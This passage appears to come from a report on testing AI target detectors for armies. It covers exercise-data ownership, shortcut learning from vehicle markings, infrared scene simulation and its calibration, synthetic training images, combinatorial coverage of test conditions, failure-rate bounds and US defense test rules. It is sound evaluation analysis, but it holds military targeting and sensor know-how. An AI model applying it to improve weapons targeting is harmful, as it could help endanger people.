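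Deciding who owns the recordings can be just as difficult. Manson describes it as an achievement in itself that Maven persuaded different groups to let it collect video, including footage from helicopters. Years of older drone video proved unusable because it did not fit the current systems. At Capstone 6, a single recording could involve a drone maker, the company responsible for the network's data layer, an American unit and an allied army. An Army official told Breaking Defense that, with the new network, "it's all just Army data", but he was describing access within the Army. Contracts and agreements with allies should state, preferably before the exercise starts, who may keep the images and train models on them.

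### Learning the exercise instead of the enemy

A model trained on exercise data can also learn patterns specific to the exercise. At Fort Irwin, the opposing force fought partly in Strykers, American armored vehicles that the 4th Infantry Division uses too. Training data collected there would therefore contain Strykers on both sides. A model trained on that data to separate friends from enemies could succeed only by using cues such as markings, camouflage or position, and a real enemy would share few of these.

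Stand-ins for foreign vehicles cause a related problem. The 2023 trial in England used a hired British self-propelled gun and an armored carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. Yuma's replicas travel from event to event, so developers may collect images of a replica at one exercise and test on it at the next. A model could then score well because it had learned that particular object, including its paint and dents.

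Exercises also lack real damage. A tank "destroyed" in a mock battle still looks intact, so images of it cannot teach a model to recognize a wreck. In Ukraine, Maven's models could not pick out tanks with their turrets blown off.

Developers can check for such shortcuts by keeping whole vehicles, units and exercises out of the training data and testing the model on them. After a mock battle, testers can also cover or swap the two sides' markings and film the same vehicles again from the same place. If this changes which Strykers the model labels hostile, the model has learned to rely on the markings.

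## Checking simulated scenes against field imagery

A simulator can make images of conditions that no test center, exercise or year-round route has recorded. Developers use these images to train and test detectors. Both uses require field recordings to check that the images resemble what a real camera would have produced.

### From terrain to image

In the early 1990s, the US Defense Department's Smart Weapons Operability Enhancement program (SWOE) built a complete chain of software for simulating infrared scenes. Welsh (1992) explains in *Joint Test and Evaluation Program Test Design* that SWOE did this because developers had tested guided weapons against a few fairly easy scenes, and the results did not reliably predict how the weapons would perform elsewhere.

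The software starts from a map of elevation, soil and vegetation. It adds trees and vehicles, each typically built from 3,000 to 20,000 triangles, and looks up how well each material absorbs sunlight and emits and conducts heat. A thermal model uses weather records to calculate the temperature of every surface. Other programs calculate the radiation leaving those surfaces and how the air alters it on the way to the camera, then project the result onto a flat image. SWOE's images represented the energy arriving at the front of a sensor. To imitate a particular camera, a developer also has to add the blur of its lens, the noise of its detector and its automatic brightness adjustment.

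Visible-light images are simpler in one respect, because they depend on the sun, sky and materials at that instant. A thermal image depends on surface temperature, which *VisionSIM* (2026), a paper on a robot simulator, describes as the accumulated result of the power absorbed over the preceding seconds to hours. The simulator therefore has to keep track of the heat entering and leaving each patch of surface:

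*C* × (change in *T* per second) = *aS* + *e*(*D* − σ*T*⁴) + *h*(*A* − *T*) + *G* − *W*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *C* | Heat needed to warm one square meter of the surface layer by one degree |
| *T* | Surface temperature, in kelvin |
| *a* | Share of sunlight that the surface absorbs |
| *S* | Sunlight reaching the surface |
| *e* | Emissivity, or how well the surface emits and absorbs heat radiation, from 0 to 1 |
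| *D* | Heat radiation arriving from the sky and surroundings |
| σ | The Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m² per kelvin to the fourth power |
| *h* | Heat exchanged with the air per degree of difference, which rises with wind |
| *A* | Air temperature, in kelvin |
| *G* | Heat conducted from below or behind, such as from an engine |
| *W* | Heat used to evaporate water or melt ice |

*C* determines how much history the simulator needs. Suppose a steel surface loses 15 watts per square meter, to air and radiation combined, for each degree above its equilibrium temperature. After a cloud covers the sun, a sheet 1 millimeter thick completes about two-thirds of its cooling in 4 minutes, while armor 20 millimeters thick takes about 80 minutes. An hour after the cloud arrives, a truck's hood has finished cooling, but a tank's side is still warm from the sun.

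Once the temperatures are known, the simulator calculates the radiance that reaches the camera. Radiance is the power arriving from a given direction, per unit of area and angle:

*L* = τ × (*e* × *B* + *r* × *R*) + *P*

Here *L* is the radiance the camera receives, *B* is the radiance of a perfect emitter at the surface's temperature, and *e* is the share of *B* that the surface emits. *R* is the radiance falling on the surface from the sun, sky and surroundings, and *r* is the share of *R* that the surface reflects. Both *e* and *r* apply to the camera's wavelengths, and they add up to 1 for an opaque surface. The air transmits a share τ of the emitted and reflected radiance. *P* is the path radiance, which the air emits or scatters toward the camera.

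### How a small temperature error reverses a target

Suppose a mid-wave infrared camera views a parked truck at night. The truck is at 22 °C and the ground at 20 °C, and both are nearly perfect emitters, so reflections are negligible. The air transmits 70 percent of the radiation and adds 0.43 watts per square meter per steradian of its own, the unit used for all radiances below. A simulator gets everything right except the ground temperature, which it sets 3 °C too high, perhaps because it assumes the wrong soil moisture.

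| Surface | Temperature | Radiance leaving it | Radiance at the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 22 °C | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| Ground, true | 20 °C | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Ground, simulated | 23 °C | 1.62 | 1.56 |

The simulated ground is only about 8 percent too bright, but that is enough to make the truck look darker than its surroundings instead of brighter. A detector that relies on warm vehicles standing out from the background could find the real truck and miss the simulated one.

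Errors in the modeled atmosphere affect the contrast between a truck and the ground beside it less than errors in surface temperature do. The path radiance is the same for both, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A wrong transmission makes the contrast too strong or too weak, which matters for a faint target, but it can't make a truck that is brighter than the ground look darker than it. Modelers should therefore be especially careful with surface temperatures near thermal crossover, when the true contrast is close to zero.

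### Calibrating on recorded scenes

Teams calibrate a simulator by repeatedly recording a real scene along with its weather, simulating the same scene, comparing the two, and adjusting the simulator. They then test the adjusted simulator on other scenes that they held back, because otherwise they can't tell whether they have improved the physics or only fitted the simulator to one set of conditions.

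*The Smart Weapons Operability Enhancement (SWOE) Program* (Hardaway, 1994) describes field tests planned for comparing synthetic scenes with field imagery. Teams recorded infrared images and detailed measurements of the environment at Grayling, Michigan, in September and October 1992 and at Yuma in April and May 1993. The program then generated matching synthetic scenes. Welsh chose Grayling to represent NATO's part of Europe and Yuma to represent southwest Asia. Planners favored seasonal transitions, such as leaf fall and the desert bloom, because changing contrasts cause false alarms.

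The SWOE software takes more than 100 inputs, but Welsh required field teams to measure only about 10 percent of them at each test, including air temperature, wind, precipitation, low cloud and soil type. Welsh rated the soil's emissivity, heat capacity and thermal conductivity as "Not Feasible" to measure, so the software used default values for them. This was understandable in 1992, but these properties help determine ground temperature, and the truck example shows that even a small error can make the contrast wrong.

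Welsh asked for most weather readings to be taken every minute and averaged over 15 minutes. That is fine for thick armor, but a thin hood can cool and warm again within 15 minutes as clouds pass, and the average can hide that change.

A good match at one time of day can also hide two errors that cancel. Suppose a surface loses 100 watts per square meter to a clear sky and receives 800 from the sun at noon. The table gives its steady temperature relative to the air for two sets of invented properties.

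| Sunlight absorbed | Heat lost per degree | At noon | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 W/m² | 25 °C warmer | 5 °C colder |
| 50% | 12 W/m² | 25 °C warmer | 8.3 °C colder |

A team that calibrated only at noon could not tell which of these two sets was right, and if it chose the wrong one, its night scenes would be off by more than 3 °C. The team needs recordings from day and night, in calm and wind, and under clear and cloudy skies. The held-back scenes should likewise come from different days, because frames from the same afternoon would share the same canceling errors.

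*TRR* (2026), a paper on another robot simulator, is a recent, small-scale example of the loop. Its developers measured the temperatures of a Piper robot and fitted the simulated camera's response to pairs of temperatures and gray levels. They then held the settings constant and scored the result on ten poses left out of the fitting. This fairly tests whether the simulator can show the robot from a new angle, but not how the robot would warm up or cool down. *TRR* acknowledges that estimating the properties that govern heating and cooling would require real and simulated records with matching shapes, contact areas, surroundings and measurement times.

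### Three standards of agreement

People who call a simulated scene "validated" may mean different things. The least demanding standard is that its pixels have the right statistics, such as the spread of brightness or the amount of fine texture. SWOE planned to compare real and synthetic scenes with repeatable statistical tests. Pixel statistics are easy to calculate and help locate faults. However, shuffling all the pixels in an image leaves its brightness distribution unchanged, so a single statistic can match even when the scene is nonsense. A statistical test may also miss a difference because the team had too few images.

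A stricter standard requires a detector to score similarly on matched real and synthetic scenes. In *Performance of an automatic target recognizer algorithm*, Walters, Hoover and Ratches (2000) compared a recognizer's results on real images and on two synthetic versions. *Comparison of ID performance using real and synthetic imagery* describes a similar Night Vision directorate experiment, in which trained observers identified targets in real thermal images and in synthetic ones generated with the real sensors' characteristics.

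To meet this standard, testers should compare results scene by scene, because equal averages can hide different errors. If a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles in the real images and 80 of 100 in their synthetic twins, it may have missed a different 20 each time. The two sets of results would then disagree on 40 vehicles, and the simulator would be useless for predicting which scenes cause trouble. Testers should repeat the comparison whenever the detector changes.

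The third standard is that a detector trained on synthetic images works on real ones. It is the most popular standard in recent research because developers usually want more training data. But it only shows that the images are useful for training, and plainly inaccurate images can meet it.

Mital and colleagues showed this with the Night Vision directorate's infrared images. Besides adding the synthetic side views described earlier, they estimated how much each part of an image contributed to the detector's decision. They found that the detector confused the hot engine panel of the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft vehicle, with the hot exhaust of the BTR-70, an armored carrier. So they made the synthetic engine much darker than the real one. They also made the body of a synthetic sport utility vehicle more realistic, to help the detector tell it apart from the BTR-70.

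| Training images | Score on real side views |
|---|---|
| Real only | 90.0 |
| Real plus original synthetic | 94.6 |
| With a more realistic sport utility vehicle | 95.7 |
| With a less realistic ZSU-23-4 | 95.7 |
| With both changes | 96.1 |

The false engine temperature helped as much as the added realism. But Mital and colleagues looked for confusions in the test images when choosing the changes, so the last 1.5 points need confirmation on images they had not examined.

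A simulated vehicle with a dark engine is acceptable in training if the detector then does better on real vehicles. In a test it would be a mistake, because the army would be measuring how well the detector finds a vehicle that doesn't look like the real one. An army that wants to replace field tests with simulated ones should therefore require that the simulated scenes match field imagery, even if training on them has given good results.

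### Changing one thing at a time

Testers used artificial scenes long before they could train detectors on them. *Training image collection at CECOM's Center for Night Vision and Electro-Optics* (Harr, 1991) describes collecting images at the Army's Terrain Board, a physical scale model of a landscape. Staff there could hold some variables constant and change others systematically, which is hard to do outdoors.

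A scale model has its own limits. Thermal response changes with size, so if a model tank's walls are a hundredth as thick as the real ones, they heat up under a lamp about a hundred times as fast. The setup also lacks the kilometer of air that would separate the camera from a real tank in the field.

In *Multidimensional Automatic Target Recognition System Evaluation*, Kolodzy describes an "electronic terrain board" that researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory created on a computer, starting from real laser, infrared and visible measurements with a resolution of 15 centimeters. Developers could alter the measured scenes to see how sensitive a recognizer was to each change. This is a good compromise, since most of the scene is real and only the alteration needs checking.

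Simulation also works well for comparing cameras. In Edwards and Vollmerhausen (2001), *Use of synthetic imagery in target detection model improvement*, observers searched for targets in thermal scenes that the Night Vision directorate had simulated. The simulator could show the same scene and target with different resolution, noise or sampling. If the ground is 2 °C too warm in every version, the comparison may still rank the cameras correctly, even though the detection rates are wrong. The ranking would be less reliable if the error made the target nearly invisible.

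### Training on synthetic images

In 2020, the Army's Aviation and Missile Center and Lockheed Martin began studying whether detectors for real infrared images could be trained on synthetic ones. Perez, Vanstone and colleagues (2023), in *Generating synthetic IR imagery to train modern deep learning detection and recognition*, describe a set of synthetic images that resemble the Night Vision directorate's public images without copying them. They based the targets and backgrounds on the general thermal conditions during the real collection, and the simulated sensor on measurements.

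This is a more realistic test than reproducing each real frame, because an army preparing for a new area would know its general conditions but not the exact scene. However, the conditions still came from the collection used to test the detectors, so success would not show that the method works for a climate where no imagery has been recorded.

*Synthetically generated image dataset for military relevant machine learning experiments* (Vanstone, 2023) presents desertSim, a public set of more than 47,000 synthetic infrared images of armored vehicles with different engine states, times of day and amounts of clutter. Vanstone calls the vehicles' signatures realistic. Because this is the producer's own description, a buyer should check it, and can do so by training a model on desertSim and testing it on a public set of real images, as Vanstone intended.

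Mixtures of real and synthetic images have done well in several experiments. With 9,000 training images in total, Mital and colleagues found that 5 percent real and 95 percent synthetic gave about the same score as all real, and that an even mix did best. But 450 field images may not be enough at other sites, because the real training and test images in this experiment came from the same valley. The synthetic images therefore mainly had to supply new viewing angles, which depend on geometry that 3D models represent well.

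Felter, Sustaita and Starling (2024), in *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, tested training images from a game engine and a generative model at West Point. They started with 508 real images of military vehicles, mostly drone views of the war in Ukraine, and added either 1,254 images from the Unreal game engine or 810 from Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. On 183 real test images, models trained on real and synthetic images together scored 0.719 with Unreal and 0.700 with Stable Diffusion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both scores were roughly 10 percent better than with real images alone. Training on synthetic images and then real ones worked almost as well, but the reverse order did not help significantly, and synthetic images alone did poorly.

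Part of the gain may have come from longer training. Felter and colleagues trained for 300 passes through each set, so a model trained on a larger, mixed set was also adjusted more times. They found smoke, fog and rain hard to reproduce, so the method was weakest in the conditions for which an army would most want extra images. Some of the generated tanks also had no main gun.

Generative models have improved quickly since then, but thermal images remain difficult for them. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) used one model to caption photographs from the web and another, FLUX, to turn the captions into backgrounds that looked like infrared. They removed the obviously faulty backgrounds, leaving 1,362, and added 3D drones, motion, fog and noise to make 20,000 images. They then tested detectors on 3,000 real images from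 long-wave infrared cameras.

Every detector except Faster R-CNN did worse when trained on the 20,000 synthetic images than when trained on just 100 real ones. Faster R-CNN had scored only 0.012 with the real images. All the detectors did better when trained on the synthetic set and then on the 100 real images than when trained on the real images alone. The best one scored 0.713, or 0.723 when the researchers also added pictures of birds. They did not repeat the runs with different random starting values, so the difference may be due to chance.

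Liiv and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap, separating pixel statistics from the way a vision model represents the images. Added noise gave the synthetic images about the right overall texture, but the scenes were still unrealistic. Real drones had uneven heat across their surfaces, and a measure of sharp brightness changes was more than four times as high for them as for the synthetic ones. The synthetic backgrounds, by contrast, were too detailed. They kept distinct leaves and rocks, whereas real thermal backgrounds often fade into a nearly uniform gray as surfaces approach the same temperature.

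These faults are not surprising, because Liiv and colleagues' method does not calculate a heat balance. They set each drone's brightness at random and raised it against dark backgrounds to keep the drone visible. They describe the images as infrared-like and do not claim physical accuracy. Other generative models, including F-ViTA (2025), which Liiv and colleagues cite, convert visible-light photographs into thermal images. The converted images keep the layout of a real place, but a visible-light photograph of a parked tank doesn't normally show whether its engine has just been running.

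### Conditions that nobody has recorded

Developers most want simulation for conditions missing from their recordings, such as brief, rare weather that did not occur during a team's visit, so they have no images of those conditions to check the simulation against. A simulator that closely matches images of clear days at Yuma may be badly wrong about wet snow, and the Yuma comparison would not reveal the error.

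The argument for trusting a simulator beyond its test sites is that the physics stays the same. Steel stores heat in the same way in Siberia as in Arizona, so a simulator with the right inputs should get its temperature right in both. SWOE relied on this argument. Hardaway lists among its goals extending results from test sites to "denied areas", where the US military could not test. *Smart weapons operability enhancement synthetic scene generation process* (Koenig, Welsh and Wilson, 1995) later described the process as validated, after comparisons at Grayling and Yuma in two infrared bands.

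The case for extrapolating a simulation to untested conditions is strong when someone has measured the inputs and the same physical processes apply. A modeler who knows a vehicle's shape, paint and armor thickness can predict the temperature of its dry, unheated surfaces on a colder or cloudier day with some confidence. The effects of distance and viewing angle also extrapolate well, as does the loss of radiation in clear air of known humidity.

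It is much weaker for natural ground, because SWOE's software had to use assumed soil properties. Wet sand conducts heat several times better than dry sand, so a default conductivity that worked at Yuma in April could be wrong after rain.

New conditions can also introduce a process that the calibration never tested. For example, if snow at 0 °C gains 100 watts per square meter for an hour, about 1 kilogram per square meter melts and the surface stays at 0 °C. On dry ground the melting term in the heat balance is zero, so a simulator could have that term completely wrong and still match every desert recording. SWOE's thermal models did cover snow and ice, but Welsh gave first priority to four of the plan's seven seasonal visits, and neither midwinter visit was among them.

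Physics also can't determine what a scene contains. The equations give the temperature of a snowdrift once the modeler has placed it, but the modeler has to decide how snow lies on a truck, how a crew hangs a net and what villagers leave in their yards. Measurements can inform those choices but can't settle them. Generative models are trained on huge numbers of photographs and may arrange such details more naturally. However, they have no measured soil or weather from which to calculate a temperature, so the reply about physics doesn't apply to them.

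Developers can estimate how well a simulator extrapolates by withholding some of their recordings. They could calibrate it on recordings from Yuma and from autumn at Grayling, predict the detection rate for the spring thaw at Grayling, and only then look at the real thaw images. If the prediction is off by 20 percentage points, they should expect errors at least that large for conditions less like anything recorded. The test requires no extra fieldwork, but it works only once, because the thaw images are no longer an independent check after developers use them to adjust the simulator.

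They can also run an unrecorded scene with a range of plausible inputs. In the truck example, suppose the ground would be at 17 °C if the soil were dry, 20 °C if damp and 23 °C if wet. The truck at 22 °C would then be 5 °C warmer than the ground, 2 °C warmer, or 1 °C colder. If the detector finds the truck in all three cases, soil moisture probably doesn't matter much. If it misses the truck in one of them, someone has to measure the soil moisture, because more simulation won't settle the question.

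## Measuring how much a field campaign has covered

If an army describes a detector as "tested in desert, arctic and jungle", a buyer learns only the kinds of place where it was tested. The buyer would also need to know which seasons, light and weather the testers encountered in each place, and on how many separate occasions. Combinatorial testing, a branch of software testing that deals with combinations of settings, offers a way to measure this coverage.

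### A grid of conditions

Suppose testers agree on four factors, each with a few possible values.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Environment | Desert, arctic, jungle |
| Season | January, April, July, October |
| Light | Daylight, twilight, moonlit night, dark night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, falling snow, blowing dust |

One value of each factor makes a cell, such as a dark, rainy October night in the jungle. There are 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 192 cells, and full coverage is the share of them in which testers have tried the detector. Pairwise coverage is the share of two-factor combinations, such as arctic with April or rain with moonlight, that occurred anywhere in the tests. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage for combinations of any number of factors, *t*:

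coverage = different *t*-factor combinations in the data ÷ all valid *t*-factor combinations

Suppose the team visits each environment once. It goes to the desert in July and gets clear weather and dust, to the Arctic in January and gets clear weather and snow, and to the jungle in October and gets clear weather and rain. At each site it tests in both kinds of weather at all four light levels. This assumption is generous, because a team on a short visit may well not get the weather it needs.

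Each visit covers 8 cells, so the campaign covers 24 of 192, or 12.5 percent. Its pairwise coverage is 65 percent.

| Factors | Possible pairs | Tested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and season | 12 | 3 |
| Environment and light | 12 | 12 |
| Environment and weather | 12 | 6 |
| Season and light | 16 | 12 |
| Season and weather | 16 | 6 |
| Light and weather | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 84 | 55 |

The first test run covers 7 percent of the pairs but only 0.5 percent of the cells, because each cell contains six pairs and each pair appears in many cells. The pair of Arctic and April, for example, appears in 16 cells, and a test in any one of them covers it.

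A report should also state which formula it uses. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "simple" coverage as the share of factor pairs for which every combination of values has occurred. Only two of the six rows in the table are complete, so the same campaign would score 33 percent by that definition.

### Failures that each measure misses

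Pairwise coverage is most useful when a failure depends on only one or two conditions, as with many software faults. Kuhn's 2012 slides, *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describe a medical device that failed when altitude was set to zero and flow was below 2.2 liters per minute. Testing every pair of settings would have found the fault.

NIST's review of 15 years of medical device recalls also found a fault that needed four conditions at once. It appeared when a pump had given a requested dose, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* points out that pairwise testing would probably miss it.

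If every combination could occur, 16 well-chosen cells would cover all 84 pairs in the grid. Only one of those cells would combine snow with moonlight, and it might be in the desert rather than the Arctic. A detector that failed only in snow, by moonlight, in the Arctic could therefore pass a campaign that covered every pair. Testing all 192 cells would probably expose that failure, but it would still miss one caused by fog, which is not in the grid, or by wet snow if the snow during the tests was dry.

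Covering the 16 cells would also be expensive. They include every environment in every season, so the team would have to make at least 12 visits instead of three. The number of visits usually affects the cost of a field test more than the number of runs does.

The list of missing pairs is more useful to a planner than the score. The three-visit campaign is missing 29 pairs. Nine combine an environment with a season, and another eight involve April, which the team skipped. Returning to the Arctic in April and testing in both clear weather and rain would add eight pairs and raise pairwise coverage to 75 percent.

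The campaign's 65 percent coverage is fairly low by the standards of careful software testing. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that 7,489 tests of a NASA spacecraft covered about 94 percent of pairs. Open-source tests of TLS, which encrypts web traffic, covered less than half. Software testers can set any combination they like, but a field team has to wait for some conditions, such as snow, to occur.

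### Choosing the factors

Testers can raise their coverage without more testing by using a coarser grid. If the team above merges rain, snow and dust into "bad weather", the grid has only 96 cells and 62 pairs. Full coverage doubles to 25 percent, and pairwise coverage rises to 76 percent. Evaluators should therefore fix the grid before the campaign starts, and the developer should not choose it.

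Including factors that have no effect on the detector would dilute the score. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a way to find out which factors matter. The researchers remove one combination of conditions from the training data, train a new model, and test it on images with and without that combination, keeping the amount of training data and the other settings the same. If the model does significantly worse on the omitted combination, that combination belongs in the grid.

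In satellite images of aircraft, the type of natural region and the hour of day affected both the share of aircraft the model found and the share of its detections that were correct. Season affected only the share found, and one measure of the satellite's viewing angle affected neither. An army could not assume the same results for a ground camera, which views much more of its scene from the side, but it could repeat the method. Training a new model for every combination takes the most resources.

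### Impossible cells and expected use

Cells that describe impossible conditions should be removed from the count. It does not snow in the jungle, and it almost never snows at any of the three sites in July. Fort Greely, Alaska, is so far north that it has no real night in July. Removing these 30 cells and two pairs means the campaign has covered 24 of the remaining 162 cells (15 percent) and 55 of the remaining 82 pairs (67 percent).

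Testers should be careful about calling a combination of conditions impossible. Lanus and Freeman illustrate pairwise coverage with four animals: an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl. Ten of the 12 possible pairs of traits appear among them. One of the two missing pairs is having hair but not giving birth to live young, which is true of the platypus. Similarly, snow in the desert is rare at Yuma but normal in the Gobi.

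The remaining cells are not equally important, so testers can weight each by the share of operating hours the army expects to spend in it. The example campaign covered only one season in each environment, so if the army expects to operate evenly through the year, the campaign's weighted coverage cannot exceed 25 percent, however the army divides its time among environments. If the army expects to spend 80 percent of its hours in the Arctic in January, almost all of them in clear weather or snow, the campaign's weighted coverage is nearly 80 percent.

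These weights depend on a forecast of where and when a war will happen. Such forecasts are often wrong, so testers should also report the unweighted figure. They may want to give extra weight to rare conditions in which an error would be especially harmful, such as smoke in a village.

A commander with a particular deployment in mind can ask a more direct question, which is how many of the pairs there will be new. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* calls this set difference coverage:

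share of new pairs = pairs in the deployment but not in the tests ÷ all pairs in the deployment

Suppose the army sends the detector to the Arctic in April, where it will operate at all four light levels and in clear weather, rain and snow. That deployment contains 27 pairs, and the campaign missed nine of them, or 33 percent. If the army instead sent it to the Arctic in January, with only clear weather and snow, the campaign would have missed none of the pairs.

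Some evidence suggests that this measure predicts when a model will do worse in a new area. Lanus and Freeman describe a model that was trained to recognize aircraft in images of Southern California and did worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on the northern images had no such drop in the south. The northern images covered 10 percent more of the southern pairs than vice versa. This comparison involves only two regions, and other differences between them may have contributed. In a separate experiment, retraining with a few target-area images chosen to fill gaps in coverage worked better than using the same number chosen at random.

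### How much evidence a cell contains

A single image is enough to mark a cell as covered. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge that the early measures recorded only whether a combination was present, although how often it appears also affects learned models. Testers therefore need to report how much evidence they have in each cell.

Take the best possible result, in which the detector passes every trial. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

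upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It is poor for only a few trials.

| Independent trials, no failures | Exact upper bound | 3 ÷ *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not meaningful |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

One successful trial is compatible with a detector that fails 95 percent of the time. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two failures raise it to about 6.3. Testers have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. For a detector that watches a road, a failure might mean never reporting a truck during its approach, since missing it in a few frames would do little harm.

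Frames from one storm, like frames from one run of video, are not independent trials. The same rough correction applies, dividing the number of frames from a storm, *m*, by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *r* is now the correlation between the detector's results on two frames from the same storm. The table applies this correction to 3,000 frames without a failure, if they come from one storm or from five, assuming that different storms are independent.

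| Correlation, *r* | Effective trials, one storm | Upper bound | Effective trials, five storms | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 97 | 3% | 429 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% | 49 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 78% | 10 | 26% |

A team that ignored the correlation between frames from the same storm would report a failure rate of at most one in a thousand, but with a correlation of 0.1, the true rate could be one in four. Five storms provide about five times as much evidence as one for the same number of frames stored and labeled.

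Testers can't estimate the correlation from a perfect result, because there is no variation to measure. They could use a value from a cell in which the detector sometimes failed. A more cautious choice is to count each storm as one trial, however many frames it contains. At six storms a winter, 60 trials would take ten years.

Collecting 60 independent trials in each of the 162 possible cells would take about 9,700 trials, more than any army is likely to run. Testers can reduce the number by assuming that the factors' effects mostly add up and estimating each effect from all the cells at once. Trials on snowy Arctic nights then provide some evidence about snowy Arctic days. This is standard practice in designed experiments, but it is riskier for learned perception because an unusual combination of conditions can cause a failure that the separate effects do not predict.

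Another way is to draw the trials at random from the conditions in which the army expects to operate. Sixty such trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 5 percent on the overall failure rate, however many cells the grid has. But there is a 55 percent chance that 60 random trials will miss a condition that makes up 1 percent of expected use. A campaign therefore needs both random trials, to estimate how often the detector fails, and deliberate tests in unusual cells, to find the conditions in which it fails.

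### Coverage in a model's own feature space

A grid contains only factors that people have named and divided into steps. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that combinatorial testing requires a finite set of values, so testers must divide a continuous factor, such as the sun's height, into bins. Feature-space coverage avoids this by using the numbers a neural network calculates from each image.

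The network converts each image into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called features. Images that the network treats as similar have similar lists. Testers collect a large, varied set of images from places like the area of operations and group images with similar lists into clusters. Coverage is the percentage of these clusters that contain at least one image from the test campaign. If the test images fall into 130 of 200 clusters, coverage is 65 percent.

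This method needs no labels or list of factors. If a cluster without test images turns out to contain scenes with laundry hanging between houses, the testers have found a condition they might never have thought to write down, and they can go and film it.

The main weakness is that the network may group together images that differ in an important way. Suppose a detector has never learned to recognize a truck under snow. It may place an image of a snow-covered truck in the same cluster as images of empty snowfields, some of which are already in the test set. Snow-covered trucks would then count as covered, even though the detector cannot recognize them. Testers can reduce this risk by using a different network from the one under test, although that network may also miss important differences.

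The score also depends on the choice of clusters, just as a grid's score depends on the choice of bins. Retraining the detector changes its feature space, so testers cannot directly compare scores from before and after retraining unless they compute the features with a separate network that stays fixed.

Testers could instead divide each feature into high and low values and count the combinations that the images cover. With 100 features, there are about 10^30 full combinations, so the share covered would always be practically zero. There are only 19,800 pairs of values, and a large set of images might cover most of them. But a pair of internal values has no obvious meaning, and adding random noise to an image could cover new pairs without representing any new field condition. According to *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, other researchers have criticized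 applications of combinatorial coverage to deep learning.

For these reasons, feature-space coverage is better for finding gaps than for proving that there are none. An empty cluster points to a specific gap, while a coverage score of 95 percent is harder to interpret.

### What US defense rules require

The most specific US rules are in the Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational test agencies must define criteria for judging whether a test was adequate, such as how similar the test data is to the training data, or the presence or absence of "feature interactions" in a dataset compared with the operational environment. The second example is close to the pairwise and set difference measures above. The department also lists combinatorial testing as a method testers can use.

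Test plans must describe how well the training and validation data cover the expected operating conditions. Testers must also state the range of conditions in which the system will operate and justify with evidence their conclusions about its performance throughout that range. They can argue from a sample, but the department does not specify a minimum coverage, a list of environmental factors or a number of independent trials, so an agency could satisfy the manual with a grid of either 12 or 192 cells.

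The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labeled examples, as most detectors do. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until suitable test procedures mature, so it would not cover a program that used a generative model to describe what a camera sees.

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook for developmental tests states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Rapid updates add to the difficulty and make it harder to generalize from particular tests. Programs do not have to follow the guidebook. The Department of Defense (2025) issued a separate guidebook for autonomous systems that September.

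Policy since then has put more emphasis on speed. In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, called for the latest AI models to reach troops within 30 days of public release and listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. The memo also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. Federal law requires operational tests for major weapon programs, but the detailed coverage criteria come from the manual, so the board could presumably waive them.

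The argument for speed is that troops also suffer if useful software arrives late. But thirty days is much too short for a new field campaign across the seasons. A good archive of recordings from earlier campaigns would make the department's timetable far less damaging to coverage, because testers could quickly check a new detector on recordings its developers had not used for training.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because users learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has determined when it fails. Their article is mostly about generative AI, but a gunner could stop looking at the boxes a detector draws in the same way.

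The December 2024 manual formally remains in place. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries up to July 2026, shows no change to it. But the manual may be revised or replaced, because the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's test office, promised in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals.

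### Gaps in people and test facilities

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) examined the US Air Force, which was then in the early stages of adopting modern AI. According to Federal News Network, the report found that the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI nearly as rigorously as it tests other weapons. One reason was that the Air Force had built its test infrastructure for physical systems, much as the Army built its natural-environment test centers for vehicles and guns.

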